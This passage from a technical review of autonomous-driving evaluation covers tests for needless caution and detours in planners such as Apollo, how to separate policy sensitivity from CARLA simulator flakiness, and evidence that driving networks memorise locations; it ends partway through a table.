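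Other relations follow from the geometry of the traffic. Suppose the ego vehicle merges onto a main road in front of an approaching car. If the tester moves that car further away and changes nothing else, every manoeuvre that was safe before is still safe. Li and colleagues use this idea to define difficulty. One test is easier than another if every safe way of handling the harder test is also safe in the easier one. If a policy merges in the harder test but waits in the easier one, the traffic does not justify the wait. In merges at a yield sign, they found this kind of irrational caution in 12.7% of test cases with Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu.

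For simple encounters, testers can also calculate whether merging is safe. The ego vehicle must be able to reach the merge point before the approaching car and then brake in time behind any vehicle ahead. If the approaching car is 60 m from the merge point and travelling at 15 m/s, it arrives in four seconds, so an ego vehicle that needs three seconds has time to go first. The calculation depends on the ego vehicle's acceleration and braking performance, which testers often know only approximately, and it covers only one conflict at a time.

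### Objects that should not matter

Testers can also place new objects where the car has no good reason to react to them. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) did this in *Too Afraid to Drive* to find overly cautious decisions. Their *planning invariants* limit where an object may be and how it may move. If the object stays within these limits, the planner should not abandon its decision. The team used these rules to find nine flaws in three planners from Apollo and another open-source system, Autoware. Seven of the flaws could make the car stop permanently.

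One flaw came from Apollo's safety margin, which added 0.4 m to the edge of every stationary obstacle. Apollo treated the lane as blocked if the remaining width was less than the car's own, 2.11 m by default. If a cardboard box stood just outside each edge of a 2.9 m wide lane, the calculation would leave 2.9 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 2.1 m, so Apollo would treat the empty lane as blocked.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Decictor*, extended the idea from needless stops to needless detours. They start from a seed scenario in which the car takes what they judge to be the best path. They then change the surroundings in ways that should leave that path the best, and check whether the car still takes it. Their definition of robust path planning is

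∀s′: ‖s − s′‖_δ = True ⇒ ε(τ(s), τ(s′)) = True.

Here s is the seed scenario, s′ is a variant, and τ gives the path the car drives. The left side is true if the original path is still the best one after the change from s to s′. It is not a distance, despite the notation. The function ε is true if the two paths are similar enough to count as the same decision. A policy is robust if it keeps to the original path in every variant where that path is still the best one.

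To satisfy the left side, the program puts new vehicles only in *safe zones*. It builds each vehicle's path one point at a time, with points two seconds apart. From the vehicle's speed and steering limits, it calculates the fan-shaped area the vehicle could reach in that time. It then subtracts the areas that the ego vehicle and other road users covered during those two seconds in the seed run. It picks the next point at random from what is left, or abandons the vehicle if nothing is left. The program can also add traffic cones. It may remove only objects it has added, because removing an original one could change which path is best.

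To evaluate ε, the program splits the map into 2 m squares and lists the squares each path touches. It then calculates the overlap, which is the number of squares both paths touch divided by the number at least one path touches. If the overlap is above 0.6, the paths count as the same. Suppose each path touches 50 squares. If they share 40, the overlap is 40/60 = 0.67 and the variant passes. If they share 35, the overlap is 35/65 = 0.54 and the program reports a non-optimal decision.

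The grid allows for ordinary wobble within a lane, but it has two weaknesses. It doesn't record time, so a car that stops needlessly for 20 seconds and then continues along the same path has a perfect overlap. A short detour also has less effect on the overlap when the route is long. On a straight 200 m route, a car that spends 20 m in the next lane shares about 90 of 110 squares with the original path, an overlap of 0.82.

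The search for failures works as follows:

1. Start with four copies of the seed scenario.
2. In each copy, add, remove or replace an object.
3. Run the results in the simulator and discard any in which the car crashes or does not finish, since other tools already find those failures.
4. Save a scenario as a failure if its path overlap with the seed is 0.6 or less.
5. Score the others by how far the car strayed from the seed path on average, and by how much its heading, speed and acceleration changed.
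6. Keep the four highest-scoring scenarios, old or new, and repeat until four hours have passed.

The score in step 5 rewards small deviations that may grow into a different path after further changes. When Cheng and colleagues used the grid overlap as the score instead, the search did no better than picking scenarios at random.

### What Decictor found in Apollo

Cheng and colleagues tested Apollo 7.0, a modular stack, and gave its planner perfect perception data from the simulator. The six seed scenarios included left and right turns, a U-turn and following a lane. They repeated each search ten times and also ran seven tools designed to find safety violations, along with two simpler versions of their own method. The table gives the average number of non-optimal decision scenarios, added up over the six seeds:

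| Method | Found by the grid check | Confirmed by all co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 16.7 | 9.5 |
| BehAVExplor, the safety tool that found the most | 17.2 | 8.4 |
| Safe zones without the guided search | 35.4 | 20.9 |
| Decictor | 63.9 | 38.7 |

The best competitor, with 35.4, is Decictor's own method of changing scenarios without the scoring in step 5, so the gap between 35.4 and 63.9 measures the benefit of the guided search. The comparison with the safety tools is less informative because those tools searched for something else, and Cheng and colleagues concede that the comparison may not be entirely fair.

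In one example, two obstacles stood near the exit of a junction without blocking the lane. The lane was 3.5 m wide and the car 2.1 m, but Apollo treated the lane as impassable and took the adjacent one. Cheng and colleagues sorted the failures by likely cause. In 29%, Apollo misjudged the effect of obstacles at the lane's edge, and in another 28% it misjudged the space between parallel obstacles. In 6%, it predicted that a moving vehicle would stay where it was and planned a detour around it.

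### Are the detours really mistakes?

All of these results depend on the seed path being the best one, which Cheng and colleagues judged by hand. They say that every co-author, including one with industry experience, checked each seed. Manual checking is manageable for six seeds but not for the thousands of base routes a generator can produce.

The safe zones do not guarantee that the best path stays the best. Cheng and colleagues accept this and compare their method to tests of image classifiers, which keep changes to a picture small but cannot prove that its meaning stays the same. As a check, they replayed the car along its original path in the changed scenarios, and it could complete the task in 97.9% of them. The other 2.1% of scenarios may make up a larger share of the reported failures, because a blocked path forces a detour. Even where the replay succeeded, the original path may no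 longer have been the best, since a cone beside the lane can make an empty neighbouring lane a better choice.

A cautious detour may therefore be defensible. Cheng and colleagues treat more than 0.5 m between the car and an obstacle as safe in their introductory examples, citing a Singapore driving handbook. A developer who wants a metre of clearance would regard some of the same detours as correct. Cheng and colleagues address this objection with the stricter count in the table's last column, which includes only the 61% of Decictor's cases where all the co-authors considered the new path clearly worse. They confirmed every case in the lane-following scenario, but only 3.9 of 9.4 in the left turn, where the best path is apparently harder to agree on. Because the co-authors were assessing their own tool, a panel of outside drivers would be more convincing.

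The 38.7 confirmed cases are good evidence that Apollo's planner makes needless detours around harmless objects. The full 63.9 are better treated as candidates for review. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Apollo can take different paths when a tester repeats an identical scenario, so even a confirmed detour may not recur. Cheng and colleagues repeated the whole search ten times, which makes the average count more reliable but does not show whether a particular scenario would fail again.

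## How is sensitivity measured and separated from simulator noise?

Suppose a tester runs a policy on 100 base routes and on one variant of each, and some of the outcomes differ. The tester has to measure the size of the effect and separate it from the differences that would have appeared if the policy had driven the base routes twice. In CARLA those differences can be large, because identical runs often end differently.

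### Measures of sensitivity

The *paired difference* is the variant's score minus the base route's score, averaged over all pairs. It works for the driving score, and for the success rate if a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Subtracting within each pair removes differences in difficulty between routes, but gains and losses can cancel out in the average. If the score falls from 100 to 60 on one route and rises from 60 to 100 on another, the average difference is zero.

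The *relative change* divides the difference by the base score:

relative change = 100 × (variant − base) / base.

As a relative change, a fall from 80 to 70 is −12.5% and a fall from 40 to 30 is −25%, although both policies lost 10 points. Weak policies can therefore look more sensitive than strong ones. The tester has to calculate relative change from averages over many routes, because it is undefined for a single route with a base score of zero.

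The *harmonic mean* combines the driving score D and the success rate S into 2DS / (D + S), which lies closer to the lower of the two. A policy with scores of 90 and 45 gets the same result, 60, as a policy with 60 on both, so the harmonic mean alone does not show which score is low or which one changed. In Fail2Drive, Gerstenecker and colleagues found that TCP's harmonic mean fell by 9.1% on the variants, where its success rate fell by 19.7% but its driving score barely changed (−0.8%).

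The *flip rate* is the share of pairs in which the outcome differs between the base route and the variant. Gains and losses both raise it instead of canceling out, so the tester has to report them separately. The flip rate also misses anything short of a change in outcome. In a series of narrow corridors, Bulat and colleagues found that 15 of 42 clean passes by three policies cleared a barrier by less than 13 cm, the space the researchers allow for a mirror. Those runs still had driving scores between 86 and 97.

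The *distance between planned paths* can pick up such smaller changes. The tester takes the points the policy plans to drive through, measured from the car's current position, and averages the distance between matching points on the two paths. A shift of 0.2 m at all ten points gives the same average as a shift of 2 m at one of them, though only the second is likely to put the car in another lane. A policy can also plan paths close to the expert's and still drive poorly in closed loop, as with UniAD-Base.

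### Twenty-two flips and a two-point difference

Suppose the policy passes 80 of the 100 base routes. On the variants, 12 of those passes become failures, and 10 of the 20 failures become passes:

| | Variant passes | Variant fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base route passes | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Base route fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The success rate falls only from 80% to 78%, but 22 decisions flip. A second policy that newly failed two routes and newly completed none would have the same success rates but a flip rate of 2%.

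McNemar's test shows whether the success rate changed by more than chance would explain. It uses only the pairs that flipped. If the variants are neither harder nor easier overall, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 10 in 22 tosses is 0.83, so there is no evidence of a change. Testers often use an approximation instead:

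χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

where b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction. Here it gives (12 − 10)² / 22 = 0.18, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

22 flips would have to split at least 17 to 5 to reach that level by the exact calculation, which would mean a fall from 80% to 68%. The test therefore can't rule out a moderate fall. The 95% interval for the paired difference runs from about −11 to +7 points.

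A high p-value in McNemar's test also doesn't mean that the policy is insensitive. If 11 routes flipped in each direction, the p-value would be 1, even if every flip recurred each time the tester repeated the pair. To tell whether the route changes or simulator noise caused the 22 flips, the tester has to know how often the outcome changes when the same route is rerun.

### Why both routes need reruns

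An 80% success rate does not show how repeatable the outcomes are. If a route passes with probability p, two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), because either run can be the one that fails. Very different sets of 100 routes can have the same success rate:

| Base routes | Disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|
| 80 always pass, 20 always fail | 0% |
| 60 always pass, 40 pass half the time | 20% |
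| all 100 pass with probability 0.8 | 32% |

In the first case, the variants caused all 22 flips. In the third, the tester should expect 32 flips from running the base routes twice without changes.

The variants need reruns as well, since a change may make the outcome less predictable. If a route passes with probability p and its variant with probability q, one run of each disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the same version disagree with probability p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), averaged over the original route and the variant. Subtracting this average from the first probability leaves (p − q)², the square of the change in the chance of passing.

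Suppose reruns of the base routes disagree in 15% of cases and reruns of the variants in 17%. Subtracting the average, 16%, from the 22% leaves 6 percentage points. The typical (root-mean-square) change in a route's chance of passing is then √0.06, or about 24 percentage points. This estimate is rough with only 100 pairs, but it is much more informative than the two-point fall in success rate.

### How often CARLA's outcomes change

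Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, measured how repeatable CARLA is. They cut the 25 long routes of the first CARLA Leaderboard into 128 scenarios that take about five minutes each to run, and TransFuser++ drove each one 10 times. They called a scenario potentially *flaky* if the count for any type of infraction differed between runs. Of the 128 scenarios, 40 (31.3%) were potentially flaky, and 12 of those had three or more different results. In a follow-up study of the same two simulators, they found that 43.6% of benchmark scenarios were flaky.

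In one scenario, the ego vehicle met a red car at a four-way stop. In some runs it got through safely, and in others it hit the car or got stuck facing it. In another run, it got stuck, then forced its way through and hit both the red car and a motorcyclist. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that tiny differences in the vehicles' positions grew until they changed the outcome.

The number of collisions with other vehicles varied the most between runs, with an average standard deviation of 0.30 across the flaky scenarios, compared with 0.03 for red-light violations and zero for collisions with pedestrians. A single flip involving a collision with another vehicle is therefore weaker evidence of sensitivity than one involving a red light.

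The 31.3% overstates how often two runs of a scenario would flip between pass and fail. A scenario counts as flaky if the car crashes once in some runs and twice in others, even though it never passes. Ten runs also offer more chances for a difference than two. A route that fails one time in ten has a 65% chance of a mixed result over ten runs, but two runs of it disagree only 18% of the time.

The same team also tested MetaDrive, a lighter simulator that assembles roads from blocks. They ran 200 scenarios 10 times each and found no flaky ones. Even the vehicles' paths were identical across runs, which shows that driving simulation can be exactly repeatable. The comparison between the two simulators is limited, however, because MetaDrive's scenarios had no pedestrians or cyclists and a much simpler policy drove the car.

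The amount of noise depends heavily on the setup. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) examined several setups in two simulators. According to the summary of its results in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026), between 4% and 74% of tests were flaky, depending on the setup and the type of flakiness. Different simulators can also disagree with each other (*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, 2025).

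One response is to discard flaky tests, whose outcomes change between runs. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1% to 5% of tests that were flaky in its experiments. This is a poor choice for route variants, because outcomes often change when the policy is close to making a different decision, and a small change in the surroundings is most likely to matter on those routes.

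### Where the noise comes from

CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, a game engine whose developers put smooth graphics ahead of exact repetition. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, studied its effect without any driving policy. Cars and pedestrians followed fixed points through a T-junction, and the team repeated each of six tests 1,000 times. The table gives the largest standard deviation in any road user's position at any moment:

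| Test | All runs | Load up to 75%, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| A car hits a pedestrian | 59 cm | practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | practically zero | practically zero |

Load means how busy the computer's processors are. The engine divides its work among many parallel tasks, which may finish in a different order from one run to the next when the machine is busy. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar problem in another simulation. Thirty runs with the same setup produced different results even without artificial sensor noise, partly because the programs did not wait for each other and their computing times varied.

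Osikowicz and colleagues list further possible causes, including rounding errors and code that depends on the computer's real clock. Chance and colleagues disagree about rounding, because a program that performs the same operations in the same order on the same hardware makes the same rounding errors every time. Rounding therefore adds noise only when something else has changed the order.

Some flakiness appears to come from software faults. In the flakiest scenario that Osikowicz and colleagues found, the car drove through a solid street barrier in every run, but the number of collisions CARLA recorded varied from zero to five. They suspect a bug in the collision sensor.

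Bulat and colleagues ran one variant five times with the same traffic seed and got two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. Collisions also explain this difference, since the runs matched exactly until the car hit something. A collision disqualifies a run, so all five count as failures and the success rate is unaffected. The driving score is more affected by this kind of noise because it keeps changing after the crash. Differences that arise earlier, as at the four-way stop, can affect both measures.

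CARLA's pedestrians move at random even with the same seed, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (Foster, Hierons and colleagues, 2025). If a pedestrian is standing where another should appear, CARLA creates fewer pedestrians than the tester requested. In the T-junction tests, the pedestrians' movements were repeatable because they followed fixed points.

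With enough runs, a tester can still measure an effect without exact pairs. Foster and colleagues replaced the ego vehicle, a Lincoln saloon, with a much smaller BMW Isetta. For the trained version of TCP, which had learned to drive in the Lincoln, the average penalty factor fell by 0.111 (95% interval 0.092 to 0.131). When they used only half the data, so that no route had runs with both cars, the estimated drop was similar at 0.115, with a wider interval of 0.087 to 0.143.

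Rare deviations are easy to miss. In a preliminary test by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical, and the other three deviated by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 100 runs would have a 74% chance of seeing no such deviation.

### Noise from training

Reruns show how repeatable one trained network is, but training also involves chance. A *training seed* fixes random choices such as the network's starting weights and the order of its examples. In *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation*, Klingner, Müller and colleagues trained TransFuser, the predecessor of TransFuser++, on the same 167,000 images with two different seeds. The two networks had driving scores of 26.3 and 17.5. Part of that gap may be simulator noise, since even the rule-based expert, which needs no training, had a standard deviation of 7.2 points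 over three test runs.

Sensitivity can also differ between versions of a policy. Bulat and colleagues tested three saved versions of PlanT 2.0 on gaps too narrow to drive through. One version stopped in 3 of its 12 runs, and the other two never stopped. A tester with only one version could mistake behavior specific to that version for a property of the design.

The training seed should not control any part of the test. *DriveDNA* (2026), which introduces a dataset for recognising driving styles, initially used a single seed for both training and choosing the test drives. One model appeared to have an advantage of 1.16 in log-likelihood, but this shrank to 0.07 once the test drives were kept fixed.

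### Narrowing down a flaky failure

A variant may combine several changes, such as a new sign, missing cones and different buildings. If the policy fails, the tester can look for the cause by *delta debugging*, which means removing about half of the changes and rerunning the test. If the policy still fails, the tester continues with the smaller set, and otherwise restores some of the removed changes. The standard method relies on a single run at each step, so one lucky pass can misdirect the search.

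Valle and colleagues adapted the method to flaky tests. They run each reduced test 30 times, then use Fisher's exact test to compare how often it and the original fail, and the Mann–Whitney U test to compare the characteristics of the failures. To save time, a second version of their method runs the reduced test once and repeats it 30 times only if the first run does not reproduce the failure.

The method was tried on software that assigns lifts to passengers and on a small robot with a camera, but not on cars. The reduced tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals because they left out events that only added noise. For a driving route, this suggests starting the car closer to the place where it fails. The method treats the lack of a significant difference as a sign that two sets of failures are alike, which is a weakness because the statistical test could hardly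 detect a difference if only a few runs fail.

Fisher's test can also compare reruns of a single base route with reruns of its variant. With three runs of each, the test cannot reach the 5% level, since even three passes on one route and three failures on the other give a p-value of 0.10. With ten runs of each, ten passes on one route and five on the other are enough (p = 0.03). Fail2Drive and the tests by Bulat and colleagues use three runs per route and policy. Three runs are reasonable for averages over many routes, but too few to confirm a flip on any one of them.

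### A protocol for route variants

1. Fix the simulator version, the hardware and the physics time step, and keep the computer's load below 75%. Use the same set of traffic seeds for both members of a pair, then check that the traffic actually matches. A script that draws one extra random number to place a bin can change every later draw.

2. Check whether the test software interferes. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes how Bench2Drive's default controller can replace a policy's own steering with an angle towards the next target point on the route. These points can also differ substantially from those the policy saw in training. Moving a route moves its target points, so the tester should record both what the policy requested and what the car did.

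3. Measure the noise before the main test. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios 10 times each, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run.

4. Run the base route and the variant equally often, and alternate between them so that changes in the computer's load affect both. Three runs of each are enough for a first pass over many pairs. If a pair seems to flip, run both members another ten times and judge the flip by the new runs alone. The first runs are biased because the tester picked the pair for its unusual result.

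5. Repeat the test with several training seeds. *MOVER* (2026) compares driving networks over three seeds on the same 220 routes. With 100 pairs, three runs and three seeds, a tester needs 1,800 runs. At the average of 13 minutes that Foster and colleagues needed per run, this takes 390 hours on one machine. It also helps to show each route separately, as *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) does for five seeds, because an average gain may come from only a few routes.

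6. Report the paired difference, the flips in each direction and the disagreement between reruns, all with uncertainty intervals. A common way to calculate an interval is the *bootstrap*. The tester draws 100 pairs at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *TrajWAM* (2026) averages the differences on each route over its training seeds, then resamples the routes, so its intervals reflect how much the result depends on the choice of routes. Bulat and colleagues resample the runs within each variant, which covers only the simulator's noise on those particular variants. Ten runs on each of 100 routes are not 1,000 independent results. *MOVER* gives a similar warning about collisions. One network had 18 and another 29, with a p-value of 0.14 if every collision is independent.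 Several of them came from the same scene, so the real evidence is weaker.

7. Correct for the number of factors. If five factors have no effect and the tester checks each at the 5% level, there is a 23% chance that at least one will look significant. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, changed up to three of five factors at a time, including the season and the time of day. They compared results on matched routes and seeds and applied Holm's correction. This correction sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. Suppose the p-values are 0.004 for location, 0.012 for lane count, 0.02 for signs, 0.03 for roadside objects and 0.4 for scenery. Location and lane count pass, since their limits are 0.01 and 0.0125. The limit for signs is 0.0167, so the tester stops there and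 treats the effects of signs and roadside objects as unconfirmed, although both would have passed without the correction.

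## Why does a policy's decision depend on where the car is?

Moving a route a few metres down the road barely changes the policy's input, but it can change whether the car pulls out or waits. This can happen in any location, because the car has to do one or the other and closed-loop driving magnifies small differences. Policies also tend to drive worse in places missing from their training data, probably because the network has learned a shortcut and responds to the place, or to the car's position in the scene, instead of the traffic.

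### When two plans score almost the same

Many planners propose several paths, score them and drive the one with the highest score. Song, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Shake the Wheel*, describe a typical set of 18 candidates, six for each of the commands left, right and straight on. Suppose the car comes up behind a parked van and the planner gives two of its plans these invented scores:

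| Plan | Base route | Same scene, 5 m further on |
|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Pull out around it | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Neither score changes by more than 0.02, but the car now pulls out. If the scores on the base route had been 0.80 and 0.18, the same changes would not have altered the decision. A tester with access to the scores should therefore record the gap between the top two plans. A decision that flips despite a wide gap is much stronger evidence that the policy relies on whatever the tester changed than one that flips across a narrow gap.

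Two plans that score almost the same may not both be safe. *DriveSuprim* (2025) reports that the highest-scoring candidates include many bad plans that are hard to tell from good ones, so it adds a second round of scoring to separate them.

The planner chooses again several times a second, so the ranking can also flip during a single drive. In *SanD-Planner* (2026), a robot that planned from scratch at each step kept switching between two ways around an obstacle and eventually crashed. It held a steady heading once the planner also received information about its previous plan. *From Prediction to Planning With Goal Conditioned Lane Graph Traversals* (2023) measured this instability at intersections as the distance between the end points of consecutive plans. That distance was 3.65 m for a network designed to produce diverse plans, 1.51 m for one that produces a single plan, and 0.58 m for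 a rule-based planner.

Some planners therefore favour the candidate closest to their previous plan. *Drive-JEPA* (2026) gives this consistency one eighth of the weight in its final score. Song and colleagues pick the closest candidate and use it, together with the planner's earlier candidates, to generate a new set. When they added this to an existing network, SparseDrive, its success rate on Bench2Drive rose from 16.71% to 18.11%, or about three more routes out of 220. Given how much CARLA's results vary between runs, this is weak evidence that switching between plans causes many failures. Favouring the previous plan may also make the car slower to abandon it when a hazard appears.

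Holtz and colleagues note that a network that produces only one plan tends to output something between the available options. If half of its training examples pass an obstacle 2 m to the left and half pass 2 m to the right, the average path hits the obstacle.

Lamport (2012), in *Buridan's Principle*, argues that no device can always turn a continuous range of inputs into an either-or decision within a fixed time. Engineers can make undecided cases extremely rare but can't eliminate them. Some positions of the car will always lie close to the boundary between two decisions, so a flip between them is not a fault in itself. It is a fault if the boundary is in the wrong place, for example if the car pulls out when there is no room.

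### Small errors that grow

Suppose a car in a closed-loop test starts 1 cm off the correct path and the error grows by 10% every tenth of a second. The error reaches 7 cm after two seconds and 1.17 m after five, enough to put the car partly in the next lane. If the error instead shrinks by 10% at each step, it is under a tenth of a millimetre after five seconds. These rates are invented, but they show how much the car's later position depends on whether the policy has learned to steer back to the path.

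This problem, *compounding error*, is as old as imitation learning, which *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) dates to 1988. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that for some tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, a smooth policy without randomness must make larger errors in use than on the expert's recordings, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This holds even if the expert is smooth and the system damps out disturbances by itself. Earlier proofs for discrete actions, such as moves in chess, had shown much slower growth.

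The proof uses two systems that respond differently to the same commands. The expert's recordings don't show which one the policy is controlling, and any policy that copies the expert closely will make at least one of them unstable. Simchowitz and colleagues designed these systems to be difficult, so the result does not show how quickly a real car's error grows. They also found that compounding stays limited if the recordings cover a wide enough range of situations. In their simulations, committing to several actions at a time also helped.

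PDM-Lite, CARLA's usual expert, keeps the car almost exactly in the middle of its lane, so its recordings contain few examples of a car drifting and recovering. To make up for this, Holtz and colleagues randomly shifted the network's coordinate grid by up to 0.75 m and rotated it by up to 22.5 degrees during training, and adjusted the correct path to match. Without this step, the success rate fell from 57.43% to 33.64%, and the car hit fixed objects or left its lane 5.7 times as often. The open-loop error hardly changed, rising from 1.43 to 1.47 m.

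The cause of a failure may therefore lie well before the place where the car crashes. It helps to look for it where the car's paths on the base route and the variant first separate by more than they do between reruns of the same route.

### Places as shortcuts

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives a classic example of causal confusion. A network learns to drive from an expert, using images that show both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the car brakes. The expert brakes for hazards and usually keeps braking for a while, so the light predicts the next action well. The network may therefore learn to brake only when the light is already on, in which case it never starts to brake for a hazard.

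A place can mislead a network in the same way. If a pedestrian steps out every time the expert passes a certain building, the building predicts braking as well as the pedestrian does. The standard CARLA routes encourage this shortcut because each type of scenario occurs at only a few fixed places. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes shortcut learning as an open problem in end-to-end driving, including for policies built on language models.

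In the first tests of the simulator, *CARLA* (2017) evaluated three driving systems after training in only one town but under four kinds of weather. New weather caused little trouble for the modular pipeline or the imitation-learning network, but all three systems had difficulty in a new town. Because the modular pipeline also had difficulty there, the problem is not limited to end-to-end networks.

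### BevAD's landmarks

Holtz and colleagues looked for shortcuts inside their own network, BevAD. BevAD turns images from six cameras into a 100 × 100 grid that represents the surroundings from above. The planner uses this grid through *attention*, a set of weights that control how much each cell contributes to the plan.

When Holtz and colleagues plotted these weights, they found sharp peaks in distant cells, many of them hidden from the cameras or irrelevant to the drive. In one example the planner gave almost no weight to oncoming traffic, and in another it gave a lot of weight to a red light but drove through it. These plots are partly why they suspect the planner has memorised landmarks.

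They then restricted what the planner could read. A mask blocked the outer 20% of the grid on each side, and compression merged each square block of cells into a single summary, or token:

| Sides masked | Block size | Tokens | Success rate | Open-loop error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 × 1 | 10,000 | 36.36% | 1.45 m |
| Only at test time | 1 × 1 | 6,000 | 41.37% | 1.45 m |
| In training and testing | 1 × 1 | 6,000 | 41.97% | 1.53 m |
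| In training and testing | 2 × 2 | 1,500 | 48.18% | 1.43 m |
| In training and testing | 4 × 4 | 375 | 57.43% | 1.43 m |
| In training and testing | 5 × 5 | 240 | 40.91% | 1.73 m |

Masking at test time is the most informative change because it does not alter the trained network. With 40% of the cells blocked, the same network completed about 11 more of the 220 routes, so the information in those cells had probably been misleading it. Training with the mask from the start added almost nothing. The planner may have learned to rely on other misleading cues in the remaining 6,000 cells.

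Compression helped more, but most of the gain disappeared with blocks of 5 × 5 cells, and this time the open-loop error rose too. Summaries this coarse may leave out details that the planner needs even for ordinary driving.

The number of tokens alone does not explain the improvement. The best version compressed a fine grid into 375 tokens for the planner. Holtz and colleagues also tested a version that built a coarse grid directly from the cameras and gave the planner the same number of tokens. That version had a success rate of only 40.36%, and it hit fixed objects or left its lane 7.4 times as often as the best version. A coarse grid takes less detail from the images, and the planner can't go back to fine cells near its path.

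This fits the landmark explanation but does not prove it. A planner may learn more easily from 375 tokens than from 6,000, with or without landmarks. The test routes were also in towns from the network's training, where a memorised landmark should often prompt the right action. It would do harm mainly where the same place now requires a different action. Holtz and colleagues did not remove individual landmarks or repeat the comparison in an unfamiliar town, either of which would have been a more direct test.

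### Can attention maps show what a policy relies on?

The attention maps are weaker evidence than the masking. In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) compared attention with actual influence in PlanT 2.0, using more than 80,000 simulated scenes. They removed one object at a time and recalculated the plan. They counted an object as relevant if removing it changed the planned speed by more than 2 m/s or moved the path by more than 1.5 m on average. Merely listing the same objects in a different order could cause smaller changes.

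On straight roads with a single lane in each direction and one relevant object, attention flagged that object in 98.3% of cases, but it also flagged many others. Even at a stricter setting, when it flagged a single object on these roads, that object was relevant only 27.9% of the time. On straight roads with several lanes and two relevant objects, it flagged fewer than half of the relevant ones. Researchers often build attention maps from the weights in the network's last layer, but these were the least accurate of the three versions tested. Some of the false alarms are due to the high thresholds, which count an object that slows the car by 1 m/s as irrelevant. Even so, a bright spot on an attention map is not enough to show that the policy depends on what is there.

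Peaks in empty areas may also be unrelated to the scene. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that image networks reuse uninformative background patches to store intermediate results. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how such patches attract excessive attention. Nobody has shown that BevAD's planner does this with distant cells, but if it did, similar peaks would appear even without landmarks. Planners can be designed to avoid scattered peaks, as in *VLG-Drive* (2026), where the planner reads a small set of cells along the path it is about to drive.

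### Planners that remember places

A more direct test for memory compares two copies of a network, only one of which was trained on data from the test location. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) does this with NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded real driving. NAVSIM scores a planned path against the recorded scene, mainly on whether the car collides, whether it leaves the road and how much progress it makes. In the standard version of NAVSIM, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene.

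Poh and colleagues trained each network once on the standard training set and once on a set from separate areas of the same cities. They tested both versions on 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set, from places that only the standard set could have covered. The three networks with sensors scored between 3.4 and 6.1 points lower out of 100 when their training set didn't cover the test area. A network without sensors, which can't recognise a place, scored only 1.5 points lower.

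DiffusionDrive, one of the networks, lost 6.9 points where a training drive had passed in the same direction and 0.7 elsewhere. Most of the loss came from outright failures. The share of scenes that scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%, while the average score of the other scenes fell only from 92.5 to 91.1. Memory of a place thus made little difference to most plans but determined whether some of them failed.

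DiffusionDrive also draws a map of its surroundings. The standard version drew roads outside the cameras' view almost as accurately as visible ones, so it had almost certainly memorized the area. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) found something similar in networks that only draw maps. One of the best of these networks scored 72.7 on the usual test but 26.2 in new places.

Löwens and colleagues concluded that planners are unlikely to rely on memorised locations. They removed Pittsburgh from the training data of another network, DrivoR, and found no drop in a test that includes artificially rendered views away from the recorded path. When Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with DiffusionDrive and a second network, both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh but less than one in other cities. Either the different networks or the different scenes could explain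 the disagreement. The scenes are the more likely reason, because DrivoR did lose 3.4 points in the comparison of separate areas.

These results also affect how to interpret a smaller experiment with BevAD. On NAVSIM, removing the mask lowered BevAD's score by 0.7 points and removing the compression lowered it by 1.0, far smaller drops than in CARLA. If BevAD did rely on landmarks, doing so would often have raised its score on the standard NAVSIM test.

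### Leaving a town out of training

In the 2025 PlanT 2.0 study, Gerstenecker and colleagues trained their planner with and without data from Town13, then tested both versions on the 20 long routes there. They used a normalised driving score, which avoids the ordinary score's bias towards ending long routes early. The table includes TransFuser++, for which earlier results were available:

| Policy | Score with Town13 in training | Score without it | Route completed with it | Route completed without it |
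|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 28.6 | 13.4 | 90.6% | 83.4% |
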